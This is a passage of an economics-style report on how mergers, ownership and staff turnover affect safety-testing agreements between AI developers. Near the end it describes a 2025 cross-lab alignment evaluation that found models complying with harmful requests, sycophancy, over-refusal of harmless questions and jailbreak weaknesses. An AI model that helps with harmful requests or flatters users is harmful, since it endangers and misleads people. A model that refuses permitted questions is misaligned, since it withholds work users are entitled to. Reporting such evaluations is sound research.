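The merged firm is hard to punish because its rival can serve only 40 customers, leaving 60 who can buy only from the merged firm. It would never cut its price below 0.75, because selling 80 units for less would earn under the 60 it can make from those customers alone. The smaller firm can therefore sell its 40 units at about 0.75, so a price war does not hurt it much either. The two firms could let the merged firm sell more, which would lower its threshold but raise the smaller firm's.

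The threshold in this example equals the largest firm's share of total capacity, as long as no firm's rivals can supply the whole market without it. A merger that enlarges the largest firm therefore makes collusion harder. If the capacities had been 60, 30 and 30, a merger of the two smaller firms would have left the threshold at 0.50. Remedies meant to protect competition can make collusion easier. If a competition authority made the merged firm sell 20 units of capacity to its rival, the two would have equal capacity and the threshold would fall from 0.67 to 0.50. Compte, Jenny and Rey applied their model to Nestlé's purchase of Perrier in 1992, in which Nestlé sold the Volvic mineral water source to its main French rival, BSN.

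Customers do not necessarily gain when a merger makes collusion harder. In the example, the merged firm can charge high prices without anyone's cooperation, so the firms' joint profit in a price war rises from 60 before the merger to 90 after it, close to the 100 they would earn by colluding.

*Tacit Collusion, Cost Asymmetries, and Mergers* (Vasconcelos, 2005) studies firms that choose how much to produce and own unequal shares of an asset, such as factories, that lowers costs. When the firms collude, the smallest is the most tempted to breach. Its extra output hardly lowers the market price, so it gains nearly the full benefit of each additional sale. With simple assumptions about demand and costs, a firm with a quarter of the assets could raise its profit for the round by about 12 per cent by breaching, and a firm with three quarters by less than 1 per cent.

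The smallest firm has the most to gain by cheating on a collusive agreement, but the largest has the most to gain by refusing to take part in the punishment. Under the stick-and-carrot scheme that Abreu described, all the firms must flood the market for a while before they return to collusion, and the largest can raise the price noticeably by cutting its own output. Collusion therefore depends on whether the smallest firm will keep to the agreement and whether the largest will help to punish. A merger that absorbs the smallest firm can make collusion easier, and one that enlarges the largest can make it harder. If the largest buys the smallest, the result depends on which effect is stronger.

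*Mergers, Asymmetries and Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2008) reports a laboratory experiment in which subjects set prices in markets of two or three firms. The firms had limited capacity, which was equal in some markets and unequal in others. Prices were higher with two firms than with three, and lower with unequal firms than with equal ones. The second result supports theories of collusion, since the equilibrium of a single round would give the opposite ranking. When two of three equal firms merge, the market has fewer firms but their capacities become unequal, so the two effects on prices partly offset each other.

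A merged AI developer could be hard to punish for a similar reason, even though AI developers do not share out a fixed number of safety tests. Its two groups of testers can examine each other's models, so an outside partner has less to withhold. The merged developer's threshold would then be higher, as it is for the firm with better in-house testers.

### Beer prices after a joint venture

The American beer industry provides evidence from a real market. In 2008, the second- and third-largest brewers, Miller and Coors, combined their American operations in a joint venture called MillerCoors. The Department of Justice allowed it, partly because the new company could reduce transport costs by brewing Coors beer in Miller's breweries.

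Miller and Weinberg (2017), in *Understanding the Price Effects of the MillerCoors Joint Venture*, found that retail prices rose abruptly soon after the joint venture for the beers of both MillerCoors and Anheuser-Busch, the largest brewer. Some increase would be expected even without collusion, because Miller and Coors no longer competed with each other and a rival could then raise its prices too. The two economists estimated the size of that increase and concluded that it did not fully explain the rise. By their estimate, prices were 6 to 8 per cent higher than they would have been under independent pricing after the joint venture.

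In *Oligopolistic Price Leadership and Mergers* (2021), Miller, Sheu and Weinberg modelled how the brewers might have sustained the higher prices. One brewer proposes a markup above the competitive price, and the others follow if that is more profitable than undercutting it and facing competition afterwards. The leader has to keep the markup low enough for every follower to accept. They estimate that price leadership raised profits by 17 per cent over competition in 2006 and 2007, and by 22 per cent in 2010 and 2011. They attribute most of the difference to consolidation, which allowed the leader to set a higher markup.

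Before the joint venture, one large brewer faced two much smaller ones. Afterwards it faced a single, larger rival, so the market had fewer firms and they were closer in size. In theory, both changes make cooperation easier, but their effects cannot be separated in this case. The estimates also rely on a model of how drinkers switch between brands. The Belgian brewer InBev took over Anheuser-Busch in the same year, and its pricing policy may have contributed to the price increase.

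### A new owner: the Cursor case

A takeover can change a partner's incentives even when the number of firms and their relative sizes stay the same. One example is Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI, which offered its users models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In April 2026, Cursor formed a partnership with Elon Musk's company SpaceX that gave SpaceX the option to buy it for $60 billion or pay $10 billion instead, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok models. When SpaceX exercised the option in June, Cursor, an OpenAI customer, was set to become part of a rival. Fortune (2026) described SpaceX's goal as a coding agent to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

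SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a new owner took control of Cursor. The statement cites the conduct of two other companies that are now part of SpaceX, and does not accuse Cursor of any wrongdoing. OpenAI says one of them, Twitter, broke a contract after Musk bought it. Musk admitted under oath that the other, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms of service. According to Financial Express, xAI did so by using OpenAI data to train its own models.

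Business Standard's *OpenAI to end deal with SpaceX-owned Cursor, deepening Musk-Altman clash* (2026) reported that Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". Truell said OpenAI accounted for about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic, and Musk wrote that he couldn't care less.

The cut-off never took place. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. At the end of the month SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement covers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, the model OpenAI had been most anxious about in August. OpenAI said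 that the agreement strengthened protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both teams had made it possible. The companies did not disclose the financial terms.

OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic relays unconfirmed guesses from the news site TechCrunch: OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before going public, and SpaceX may have wanted to protect a product that had just cost it $60 billion.

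This was a contract to supply models for money. OpenAI and Cursor had not promised to test each other's products for safety, and the dispute did not stop any safety tests. The case still shows how a firm can inherit its new owner's reputation. In August, OpenAI gave more weight to the conduct of Musk's other companies than to nearly four years of good relations with Cursor.

In the running example with δ = 0.55, a firm should adopt permanent withdrawal only if it sees at least a 69 per cent chance that its partner has adopted it too. If a takeover lowers that estimate from 80 to 60 per cent, cooperation is no longer worth the risk, even though the payoffs and the discount factor have not changed. If the new owner can also use what it learns from tests to improve its own models, T might rise from 10 to 12, which would raise the minimum discount factor needed for cooperation from 0.50 to 0.60.

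But a bad reputation did not determine every company's response. Anthropic, which also competes with SpaceX, responded to OpenAI's notice by promising more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use data centres. Each company can therefore retaliate if the other misuses its products, much as in Bernheim and Whinston's account of firms that compete in several markets. It is not known whether this influenced Anthropic's decision.

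Anthropic's offer also weakened OpenAI's threat, because a supplier that withdraws does little harm if a competitor replaces it. Truell's figure of 5 per cent suggests that Cursor could have managed without OpenAI, though he had an obvious reason to play down the loss. A developer's threat to withdraw from cross-testing would be weak for the same reason if its partner could get equally good tests elsewhere.

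The reversal resembles the renegotiation that Farrell and Maskin warned about, but it is a poor test of their argument because OpenAI was guarding against a future breach, not punishing a past one by Cursor. SpaceX may also have accepted stricter terms in return for the fresh start, but it is impossible to judge how much it gave up while those terms remain secret.

The contract may have pushed OpenAI towards giving notice. OpenAI could cancel only within a limited period after the takeover, so it would have lost that right if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved. Giving notice kept the option open and left 76 days to bargain. A notice period can undermine cooperation because both sides know which round is the last, but here the companies used it to reach a new agreement.

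A year earlier, in June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its models after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, another coding tool. OpenAI never completed the purchase, and Windsurf regained access after a different company bought it. In both cases, the coding tool's owner or expected owner mattered more than anything the tool had done.

### Investors in more than one laboratory

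Firms can become less independent without merging if the same investors own parts of several of them. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article critical of cooperation among AI developers, argues that such stakes align the developers' incentives even without an agreement. Its main examples are Microsoft's holding of roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI and Amazon's stake in Anthropic. Taken alone, these stakes do not align the two developers' incentives, because they belong to different investors.

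Microsoft and Nvidia, which had already invested in OpenAI, announced in November 2025 that they would invest up to $5 billion and $10 billion, respectively, in its rival Anthropic. Alphabet also has a stake in Anthropic and owns a competing laboratory, Google DeepMind.

To see how a shared investor could matter, suppose each firm counts every dollar its rival earns as worth λ dollars of its own. In the running example, R becomes 6 + 6λ and P becomes 2 + 2λ. T stays at 10, because the rival gets nothing in that round. The threshold is then

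δ* = (4 − 6λ)/(8 − 2λ),

which falls from 0.50 at λ = 0 to 0.44 at λ = 0.1 and 0.37 at λ = 0.2. A firm has less reason to exploit a partner whose losses it partly shares.

Beyond λ = 0.25, the threat of withdrawal is no longer credible. At λ = 0.3, an injured firm gets 3 (its share of the rival's 10) if it keeps testing alone and 2.6 if it withdraws, so the rival knows it would rather keep testing. The same problem arose earlier when an accident at either firm would hurt both. Shared ownership supports the threat only if it is moderate, although at λ = 2/3 or more a firm would no longer gain by breaching in the first place.

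Malueg's *Collusive Behavior and Partial Ownership of Rivals* (1992) showed that partial ownership among rivals can make collusion easier or harder. Firms that own parts of each other gain less by cheating, but they also compete less aggressively after someone cheats, which weakens the punishment.

In practice λ is probably small, because an investor with a quarter of a company's shares does not set its testing budget, and the managers also answer to the other shareholders. The best-known evidence that shared investors affect competition comes from American airlines. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that shared investors raised ticket prices by 3 to 7 per cent on the average route. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, re-examined the question and found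 no such effect. Nobody appears to have made comparable estimates for AI laboratories.

A shared investor might have more influence through what it knows. If it sits on one laboratory's board and receives confidential reports from the other, it could reassure each that the other takes its tests seriously. It could also pass on secrets, which would give both a reason to tell it less.

### When the common platform changes hands

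In September 2026 The Next Web reported that Nvidia had confirmed it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and had promised to leave it open. Hugging Face runs the main website where developers publish open models, data sets and tests. Nvidia makes most of the chips that the laboratories use to train their models, and it also releases its own models. The purchase involves neither a merger of rival laboratories nor a shared investor.

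The purchase leaves the same number of laboratories able to test each other's models. But it matters if they use the platform to exchange test methods or compare results, because the platform's owner then has a stake in how the comparisons turn out. A ranking that favoured models tuned for Nvidia's chips would be hard to distinguish from an unbiased one.

Nvidia's promise to leave the site open resembles the commitments between rivals discussed in this report. Developers can punish a breach by moving elsewhere, and Nvidia would lose by driving them away, since open models on any popular site create demand for its chips. But their threat is weak if each developer stays because the others do. Laboratories that want a neutral place for their tests could keep copies on a second platform, which would make leaving easier and the threat more believable.

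### What a successor clause would have to say

A company usually remains bound by its contracts after a buyer acquires its shares, unless a contract lets the other side leave, as one of Cursor's did. An informal understanding does not carry over in this way, and the other firms must decide again what to expect. Firms should therefore write into a testing agreement what happens when a member's ownership changes.

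The clause would first have to define who takes on the duties. If the buyer runs its own laboratory, the agreement could extend testing to the buyer's models or continue to cover only the acquired firm's. Either way, the buyer's model developers should not gain access to a rival's confidential findings just because their employer bought the team that holds them. The clause could keep those findings with the acquired firm's safety staff until the other members agree to wider access, and require the firm to delete them if the members refuse.

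The agreement also needs a rule for how much merged companies contribute. If each company owes one safety finding per round, two members that merge owe one instead of two. Setting the obligation per product line would keep the total the same and preserve the other members' reason to contribute.

When a member merges, the other members will want the right to leave, but the agreement should not end automatically. Suppose each round carries a 20 per cent chance of a merger and a 20 per cent chance of losing the key staff, and interest is 2 per cent. If every merger ends the arrangement, the discount factor δ is about 0.63, too low for the firm with better in-house testers, which needs 0.67 to keep cooperating. If half of the mergers leave the arrangement intact, δ is about 0.71, which is high enough.

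The Cursor dispute suggests that members should have longer to decide than OpenAI seems to have had. They could suspend the most sensitive tests when a sale closes, keep testing for a narrow class of dangers for two or three rounds, and retain their right to leave until this trial period ends. They could then judge the new owner by how it behaves in the arrangement, not elsewhere. Talks could start when the buyer announces the deal. SpaceX announced its purchase about two months before completing it, and OpenAI gave notice only afterwards.

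A sale should not erase the record of an earlier breach. If it did, a firm that had breached would be punished only until its next change of owner. With a 20 per cent chance of a sale each round, a firm would then need a discount factor of 0.63 instead of 0.50 to keep cooperating, and an owner who had already agreed to sell would face almost no punishment. If outstanding fines and penance pass to the buyer, the buyer will pay less for the firm, so the seller bears the cost. This works only if the other members may tell a prospective buyer about the breach, which an ordinary confidentiality clause might forbid.

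A good reputation, by contrast, can pass to a buyer who does not deserve it. Tadelis (1999) showed in *What's in a Name?* that a firm's good name can be worth money to a buyer when customers cannot see that the firm has changed hands. Requiring disclosure of any change of control, including one through a parent company, would stop a careless buyer from acquiring the other members' trust along with the business.

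Some duties should continue even if a member leaves because of a sale. A firm that has found a dangerous flaw in a partner's model should still have to report it, even if either firm has a new owner.

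## Staff turnover

A firm can keep the same owner while the people who made its promises leave. A new head of testing may not continue an arrangement with a rival, or may never have heard of it. A head who expects to leave soon also has less to lose than the firm does from a breach that will be punished later.

### When a successor does not carry on

Suppose each firm has a 20 per cent chance per round of replacing the person responsible for the arrangement, and half of all successors continue it. The arrangement then survives each round at a given firm with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. If departures at two firms are independent, it survives at both with probability 0.9², or 0.81. The risk that staff turnover ends the arrangement is therefore 19 per cent per round, close to the 20 per cent assumed earlier.

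The table gives the same probability for other illustrative values.

| Chance of a new person in each round | No successor carries on | Half carry on | Nine in ten carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

Good handovers can make up for a lot of turnover. Two firms that replace the responsible person half the time, but brief nine in ten successors well enough that they continue, do as well as firms with one-fifth the turnover and poor handovers.

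A successor who has not heard of the arrangement will look like a cheat to the other firm. If the other firm then withdraws permanently, a staffing risk of 19 per cent per round ends the arrangement after about five rounds on average. If the firms instead stop for two rounds, brief the newcomer and resume, they will test each other in roughly seven rounds out of ten for as long as both want to continue. A handover does little good if the successor knows about the arrangement but thinks it wastes engineers' time.

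### A manager with one foot out of the door

A manager who gains from the arrangement only while she is in her post discounts future gains by the firm's discount factor multiplied by her chance of staying each round. If δ = 0.9 and she has a 50 per cent chance of leaving each round, her effective discount factor is 0.45, below the running example's threshold of 0.5. A breach gains 4 immediately and loses future cooperation worth 36 to the firm but only 3.3 to her, so she breaches.

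With the same δ, a manager at this firm will keep her word if her chance of leaving is below about 44 per cent. At the firm with better in-house testers, the limit is about 26 per cent. Slow detection makes cooperation harder to sustain, because she may be gone before the partner notices a breach. A manager with a 20 per cent chance of leaving has an effective δ of 0.72. That is just enough for her to cooperate if a breach goes unnoticed for two rounds, when the threshold is 0.71, but not for three, when it is 0.79.

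The two effects of turnover overlap, so multiplying their probabilities exaggerates the danger. In the first example, the arrangement has a 0.81 chance of surviving, and the manager has a 0.8 chance of staying. Their product is 0.65, below the threshold of 0.67 for the firm with the better testers. But if she stays, her own firm has no successor, so only the other firm's 0.9 chance of keeping the arrangement matters. Ignoring interest, the relevant figure is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, which is above the threshold, so she keeps the commitment.

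A small stake in the firm after she leaves can also change her decision. Suppose that her departure does not affect the arrangement, and that she values each payoff after it at a fraction a of what it would be worth to her in office. With δ = 0.9 and a 50 per cent chance of leaving, an a of about 2 per cent is enough to deter a breach, because the firm has many more rounds ahead of it than she does. If she is certain to leave before the next round, a must be about 11 per cent.

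### How managers are paid

One way to give managers such a stake is to require them to hold shares after they leave. Spagnolo (1999), in *Stock-Related Compensation and Product-Market Competition*, showed that linking managers' compensation to the share price gives them strong incentives to maintain tacit collusion if the firm pays some dividends and either defers the compensation or awards it more than once. He assumes that the stock market has perfect foresight, so the share price falls as soon as a firm cuts its prices, because investors foresee the price war that will follow.

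Investors would rarely notice a careless safety test, so the share price might not react until much later. Under a testing agreement, the manager would therefore have to hold her shares for at least as long as a breach usually takes to detect.

Other forms of pay can sustain collusion even if investors have no foresight. In *Managerial Incentives and Collusive Behaviour* (Spagnolo, 2004), managers who prefer steady profits can sustain collusion at lower discount factors than their shareholders could. Suppose a manager values each payoff in the running example at its square root. An occasional payoff of 10 then appeals to her less, and the threshold discount factor falls from 0.50 to 0.41. The manager who acted on a discount factor of 0.45 would now keep to the agreement.

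A capped bonus has a stronger effect. If a manager's bonus stops rising once the firm's payoff reaches 6, breach earns her nothing extra in the first round and reduces her bonus in every later one. Spagnolo finds that capped bonuses can support collusion at any discount factor, however short the manager's contract. The threat of dismissal can do the same if the manager's job pays more than she could earn elsewhere.

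In safety testing, such incentives could serve the public. But capping the bonus of a head of testing removes only the temptation to skimp that comes from her pay. She would still benefit from skimping if it spared an overworked team.

### How cooperation can outlast its members

Cremer (1986) gave a more general answer in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, using the theory of overlapping generations. He argued that people with limited careers will cooperate more in an organisation that lasts indefinitely than a model of a single encounter would predict. This can also work between the two firms in the running example, even if neither manager cares what happens after she leaves.

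Suppose every manager serves four rounds, and the two firms take turns replacing their managers, one every two rounds. Each manager must test properly in her first three rounds but may skip testing in her last. If a manager skips a test before her last round, both firms stop testing for good. The table shows one manager's term.

| Her round | Partner's round | What happens | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
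| 1 | 3 | Both test | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | Only she tests | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | Both test | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | Only her partner tests | 10 |

The manager earns 22 in total by following the rule, compared with 8 if nobody ever cooperated. In her third round, following the rule earns her 6 and then 10, for a total of 16, while breaching early earns her 10 and then 2, for a total of 12. In her second round, she earns nothing immediately by testing for a departing partner but 16 later, compared with 6 if she refuses. She therefore always does better by following the rule. If both managers had started and left together, they would have shared a last round, and cooperation would have unravelled from the beginning.

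The example works only if newcomers learn what happened before they arrived. Suppose the manager refuses to test in her second round, when the only witness at the other firm is about to leave. If the newcomer doesn't hear about the refusal and cooperates as usual, the manager gets 2, then 6, then 10, for a total of 18. She would have got 16 by keeping her word.

Cremer also found that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks, because they have the most future cooperation to lose and so are the easiest to motivate. Dickson and Shepsle's *Working and Shirking* describes a similar equilibrium in groups that provide a shared benefit, where members contribute early in their tenure and stop once they are senior. A testing partner would need to understand such a rule, or it would mistake a permitted lapse for a breach.

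Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved a folk theorem for organisations of this kind. Players can come close to any mutually beneficial outcome if they serve and overlap for long enough. In the example above, each firm averages 5.5 a round. If managers served twenty rounds and the firms took turns replacing them every ten rounds, the average would be 5.9, close to the 6 from permanent cooperation. The long-service condition is hard to meet for firms whose key people stay for only a few rounds.

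Other models change what the newcomers know or want. *Dynastic Repeated Games* treats a firm as a player that outlives its successive owners or managers. If each manager cares about her successors' payoffs as her own and can see everything that happened before, the game is the same as one between firms that never change their staff. Lagunoff and Matsui (2001), in *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games*, study newcomers who did not witness earlier events, which makes memory and communication part of the problem. In a testing arrangement, the person who has to pass on the record of a breach may be the one who committed it. It would be safer for each firm to keep its own record, or for an outside evaluator to keep one for both.

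A known history can also hurt a newcomer. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996), outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly, so they also judge her by the group's past. New members can then suffer for what their predecessors did, even long after the predecessors have left. Suppose a firm cheated under its last head of testing, and its partner thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the new head will cooperate. At δ = 0.75, cooperation is worth trying only if that chance is at least 20 per cent, so the partner refuses. The new head would get 0 by testing alone and 2 by doing nothing, so she does nothing, and the partner never learns that she would have cooperated.

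This trap depends on the partner being unable to judge the new head separately. The new head could escape it by offering a round of tests and asking for nothing in return, like the penance described earlier. This would cost her firm 2, which is worth it if it persuades the partner to start again.

### Turnover in the laboratory

The theory shows that cooperation can survive complete turnover, but experiments suggest that people seldom discover how. Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998), in *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, placed 77 people at Tilburg University in sequences where each made at most one choice. Each player's payoff depended on their own choice and the next player's. The equivalents of T, R, P and S were 70, 50, 30 and 15 guilders. After each choice, there was a 90 per cent chance that another player would follow.

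A player's partner could not punish them with a later move, but each player could see all the earlier choices and so could reward a predecessor who had cooperated and punish one who had not. If everyone followed the strategy of permanent withdrawal, cooperation would be an equilibrium.

Players cooperated in only 5 of 31 choices, or 16 per cent. The researchers also asked participants for complete strategies, and 28 of 39 planned to breach whatever had happened before. Only two thought of something like a trigger strategy. In a second treatment, participants read a recommendation to use permanent withdrawal and the reasons for it. Cooperation rose to 11 of 30 choices, or 37 per cent, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.06).

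Even then, 42 per cent of the submitted strategies always defected. When the researchers simulated long sequences with these strategies, cooperation began at 37 per cent and soon fell to 7 per cent, lower than the 18 per cent without any recommendation. One persistent defector was enough to make all later players with permanent-punishment strategies stop cooperating for good. A strategy that does not punish players for punishing others raised average cooperation to 23 per cent. The 2001 journal version, *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment*, also reports as its main finding that subjects failed to use the structure of the game.

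This is a hard test, since each person acted once and could not talk to the next. In *Birth, death and public good provision*, Duffy and Lafky (2015) had people play for more rounds. They put 152 students in Pittsburgh into groups of four. In every round, each member divided 100 tokens between a private account, where a token earned its owner 10 cents, and a public account, where it earned each of the four members 4 cents. In half of the groups, the same members played together for twelve rounds. In the others, one member was replaced every three rounds for 36 rounds, and most members played twelve rounds. Newcomers learned nothing about what the group had done before.

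| Average share of tokens contributed | Fixed groups | Groups with turnover |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 49% | 44% |
| All rounds | 23% | 26% |
| Twelfth round | 5% | 26% |
| A member's own twelfth and last round | 5% | 16% |
| Final round of the session | 5% | 11% |

Only the third and fourth differences are statistically significant. Turnover slowed the decline in cooperation. No matter when they joined, new members expected the group to contribute about half of its tokens, and they gave generously. Existing members seem to have responded by giving generously too, though they did not give more in the rounds when a newcomer arrived. Members gave more than the rest of their group in their first two rounds and less in their last three, much as in Dickson and Shepsle's equilibrium.

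However, the experiment is weak evidence for the punishment theory. Every member had a known last round, so contributing nothing was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated for other reasons. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018), which is closer to the theory, compares organisations that replace one member at a time with ones that replace both at once. Newcomers to the overlapping groups paid attention to the organisation's history, as the theory requires, but the results gave at best weak support to the idea that overlap increases cooperation.

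The experiments suggest that two developers can replace people gradually without harming their arrangement, and that doing so may help it. But the experiments give little reason to think newcomers will work out for themselves why their predecessors kept the arrangement going. Somebody has to explain it, and the Dutch experiment suggests that even an explanation may persuade only some of them.

### Auditors, advertising agencies and their clients

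Researchers have studied real firms to see whether a business relationship survives when the people who ran it leave. In *Role of Individual Attachments in the Dissolution of Interorganizational Relationships*, Seabright, Levinthal and Fichman (1992) used a case-control design to compare companies that dropped their auditors with companies that kept them. They argue that a relationship comes under pressure when the two sides' needs and resources no longer fit, while attachments between individuals and between the organisations hold it together. Later researchers cite the study as evidence that managers' ties help such relationships last.

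Joseph Broschak's 2004 study of advertising agencies and their clients is often cited for the argument that a relationship is more likely to end when managers leave. But Broschak and Davis-Blake noted in *Do ties break from the changing of the guard* that earlier research on advertising agencies had found no such effect for top managers, which cast doubt on the idea.

One possible explanation is that the effect of turnover depends on who leaves. *With or Without You* distinguishes executives from the managers who handle the exchange day to day, and departures at the agency from departures at the client. It also considers how many managers leave, because a relationship may survive one departure but not several. In cross-testing, the researcher who knows how the partner runs its tests may be harder to replace than the chief executive who signed the agreement.

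Firms can protect themselves against staff turnover by forming several ties to the same partner. *Executive Departures Without Client Losses* (2014) followed advertising firms' client relationships over time and found that multiple ties generally improved retention, though the benefit depended on the kind of tie. If only one person at a firm understands the arrangement and has a 20 per cent chance of leaving, there is a 20 per cent chance that nobody will understand it next round. With three such people, the chance falls to 0.8 per cent if their departures are independent, but stays at 20 per cent if they always leave together.

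These client-agency relationships differ from a testing agreement in ways that probably exaggerate the effect of turnover. A manager who joins another agency may take the client with her, ending the relationship through competition for business rather than broken trust. Some managers may also leave because the relationship is already failing. And a client pays its agency, so neither side needs the threat of withdrawal in the same way as two rivals that test each other without payment.

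### People who move between AI developers

AI researchers change jobs often, but perhaps less often than the one-fifth per round assumed in the illustration. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in its 2025 *State of Talent* report that Anthropic had kept 80 per cent of recent hires over two years, and OpenAI 67 per cent. At constant rates, the two firms would lose about 11 and 18 per cent of these hires a year, respectively. If a round lasts three months and half of all successors continue the arrangement, it would have about a 96 per cent chance of surviving turnover from one round to the next, so ordinary turnover would be a minor threat.

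Company-wide averages may be poor predictors of turnover in small safety teams, which can lose several people at once. OpenAI's "superalignment" team worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. In May 2024, both of its leaders left within days of each other, and the company dissolved the team. If an agreement had depended on a team like this, the old staff would not have overlapped with their replacements.

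It is unclear how many of the people who ran the 2025 pilot between OpenAI and Anthropic still held the same posts when the two companies negotiated in 2026. At SignalFire's rates, there is about a 73 per cent chance that two given people, one at each company, would both still be with their employers a year later. The chance that both still ran the tests is lower, because some of those who stayed would have moved to other work.

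People who leave one developer often join another. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, went to Anthropic in 2024. Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic in early 2026 to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, the job of planning for severe risks from its models. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse.

Staff moves between the two firms may help an arrangement between them. A head of testing who used to work with her counterpart at the other firm has a better idea of whether he will do his part. When the discount factor δ is only a little above the threshold and cooperation depends on trust, her judgement could decide whether the firms cooperate. She also knows how her old employer tests its models, so she can better tell a careless test from a careful one that found nothing.

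The prospect of moving also gives a manager a reason to care about what happens after she leaves. If she may later apply for a job at the partner firm, or work with its staff at a third firm, a careless test could count against her. In the earlier example, a stake of about 2 per cent in what happens after she leaves was enough to deter a breach, so even a modest concern for her reputation could matter. But this concern can deter her only if people at the partner firm can find out that she was responsible, and not just that her employer did poor work.

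The same knowledge can weaken the arrangement. A firm that hires its rival's testers learns some of their methods without cross-testing. If this raises P from 2 to 3 in the running example, the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.57. If most testers moved in one direction, the firm hiring them would depend less on cross-testing than its partner, which would then have less to threaten it with. Hired testers who know what their former employer checks could also help their new one produce a test that only looks thorough.

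Former colleagues do not always trust each other. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about its direction, and someone who resigned because she thought her employer was careless may distrust its tests. Staff moves between the firms probably help cooperation most at the beginning, when each firm has little other evidence about its partner. After several rounds, a shared log of who tested what and what they found would help a newcomer more than an old friendship between two people who may soon leave.

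## Safety-testing agreements among AI developers and the law on them

OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly reported only one round of cross-testing. In June and early July 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. Developers have since made several looser promises about safety, most of them in autumn 2026, after AI agents had repeatedly broken into other organisations' systems.

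### The 2025 exercise

Each company gave the other access through its public API. Both relaxed some of the safety filters that run outside the model, because the filters would have interfered with the tests.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). In the largest part of the exercise, an agent based on Claude invented situations and played the users. Another Claude model scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging.

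The researchers found no model "egregiously misaligned". GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack. The reasoning model o3 often did as well as the Claude models or better, though it refused more harmless requests. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

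OpenAI (2025) tested Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Both were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model out of its safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, they declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but also made more things up.

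Neither company claimed its comparison was exact. Anthropic left out o3-pro because its testing tools did not work well with the API that model needed, and it could not use tests that require access to a model's private reasoning. OpenAI reused some attacks its testers had developed against its own models, so those attacks may have missed some of Claude's weaknesses. The findings also soon became outdated, since OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August.

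In the single-round model, both firms would have run only token tests. They did not, probably in part because they published their findings. Readers of a detailed report can judge how thorough the tester was, and a company may gain by exposing faults in a competitor's product. Both effects make skimping less attractive, so the firms may not have needed a threat of withdrawal.

Publication could work less well if the tests continued for years. Each firm might go easy on the other's models for fear of a harsh report in return. The folk theorem allows this equilibrium as well as one in which both firms test thoroughly. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, and such an exchange would also give each firm a chance to ask for a gentler report. However, each published substantial criticism of the other's models.

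The exercise does not fit the fourth premise, that the firms value the future enough, because neither company promised a second round. About five quarters after the tests, they were reportedly discussing a new arrangement or had recently discussed one. If an arrangement has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each quarter, it has a 59 per cent chance of surviving five. If interest is ignored, this is enough for the firm with a threshold of 0.50, but not for the one with better in-house testers, which needs 0.67.

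On 1 August, after the tests but before publication, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to test GPT-5. Anthropic called this a direct violation of its terms of service. OpenAI said its access allowed for standard benchmarking and safety improvements.

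Dataconomy reports that the decision affected a separate OpenAI team and that OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba called it unrelated to the joint tests. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* suggests instead that Anthropic revoked the special access it had granted for those tests, but adds that both companies deny a connection.

Anthropic's decision is the clearest case so far of one AI developer punishing another for an alleged breach. Anthropic detected the conduct itself and responded without going to court. But the alleged breach was of a commercial contract, and the companies still published their test results four weeks later. They may have wanted to protect a useful arrangement from the dispute. They also had little left to withdraw, because the tests were already finished.

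### The cross-testing talks of 2026

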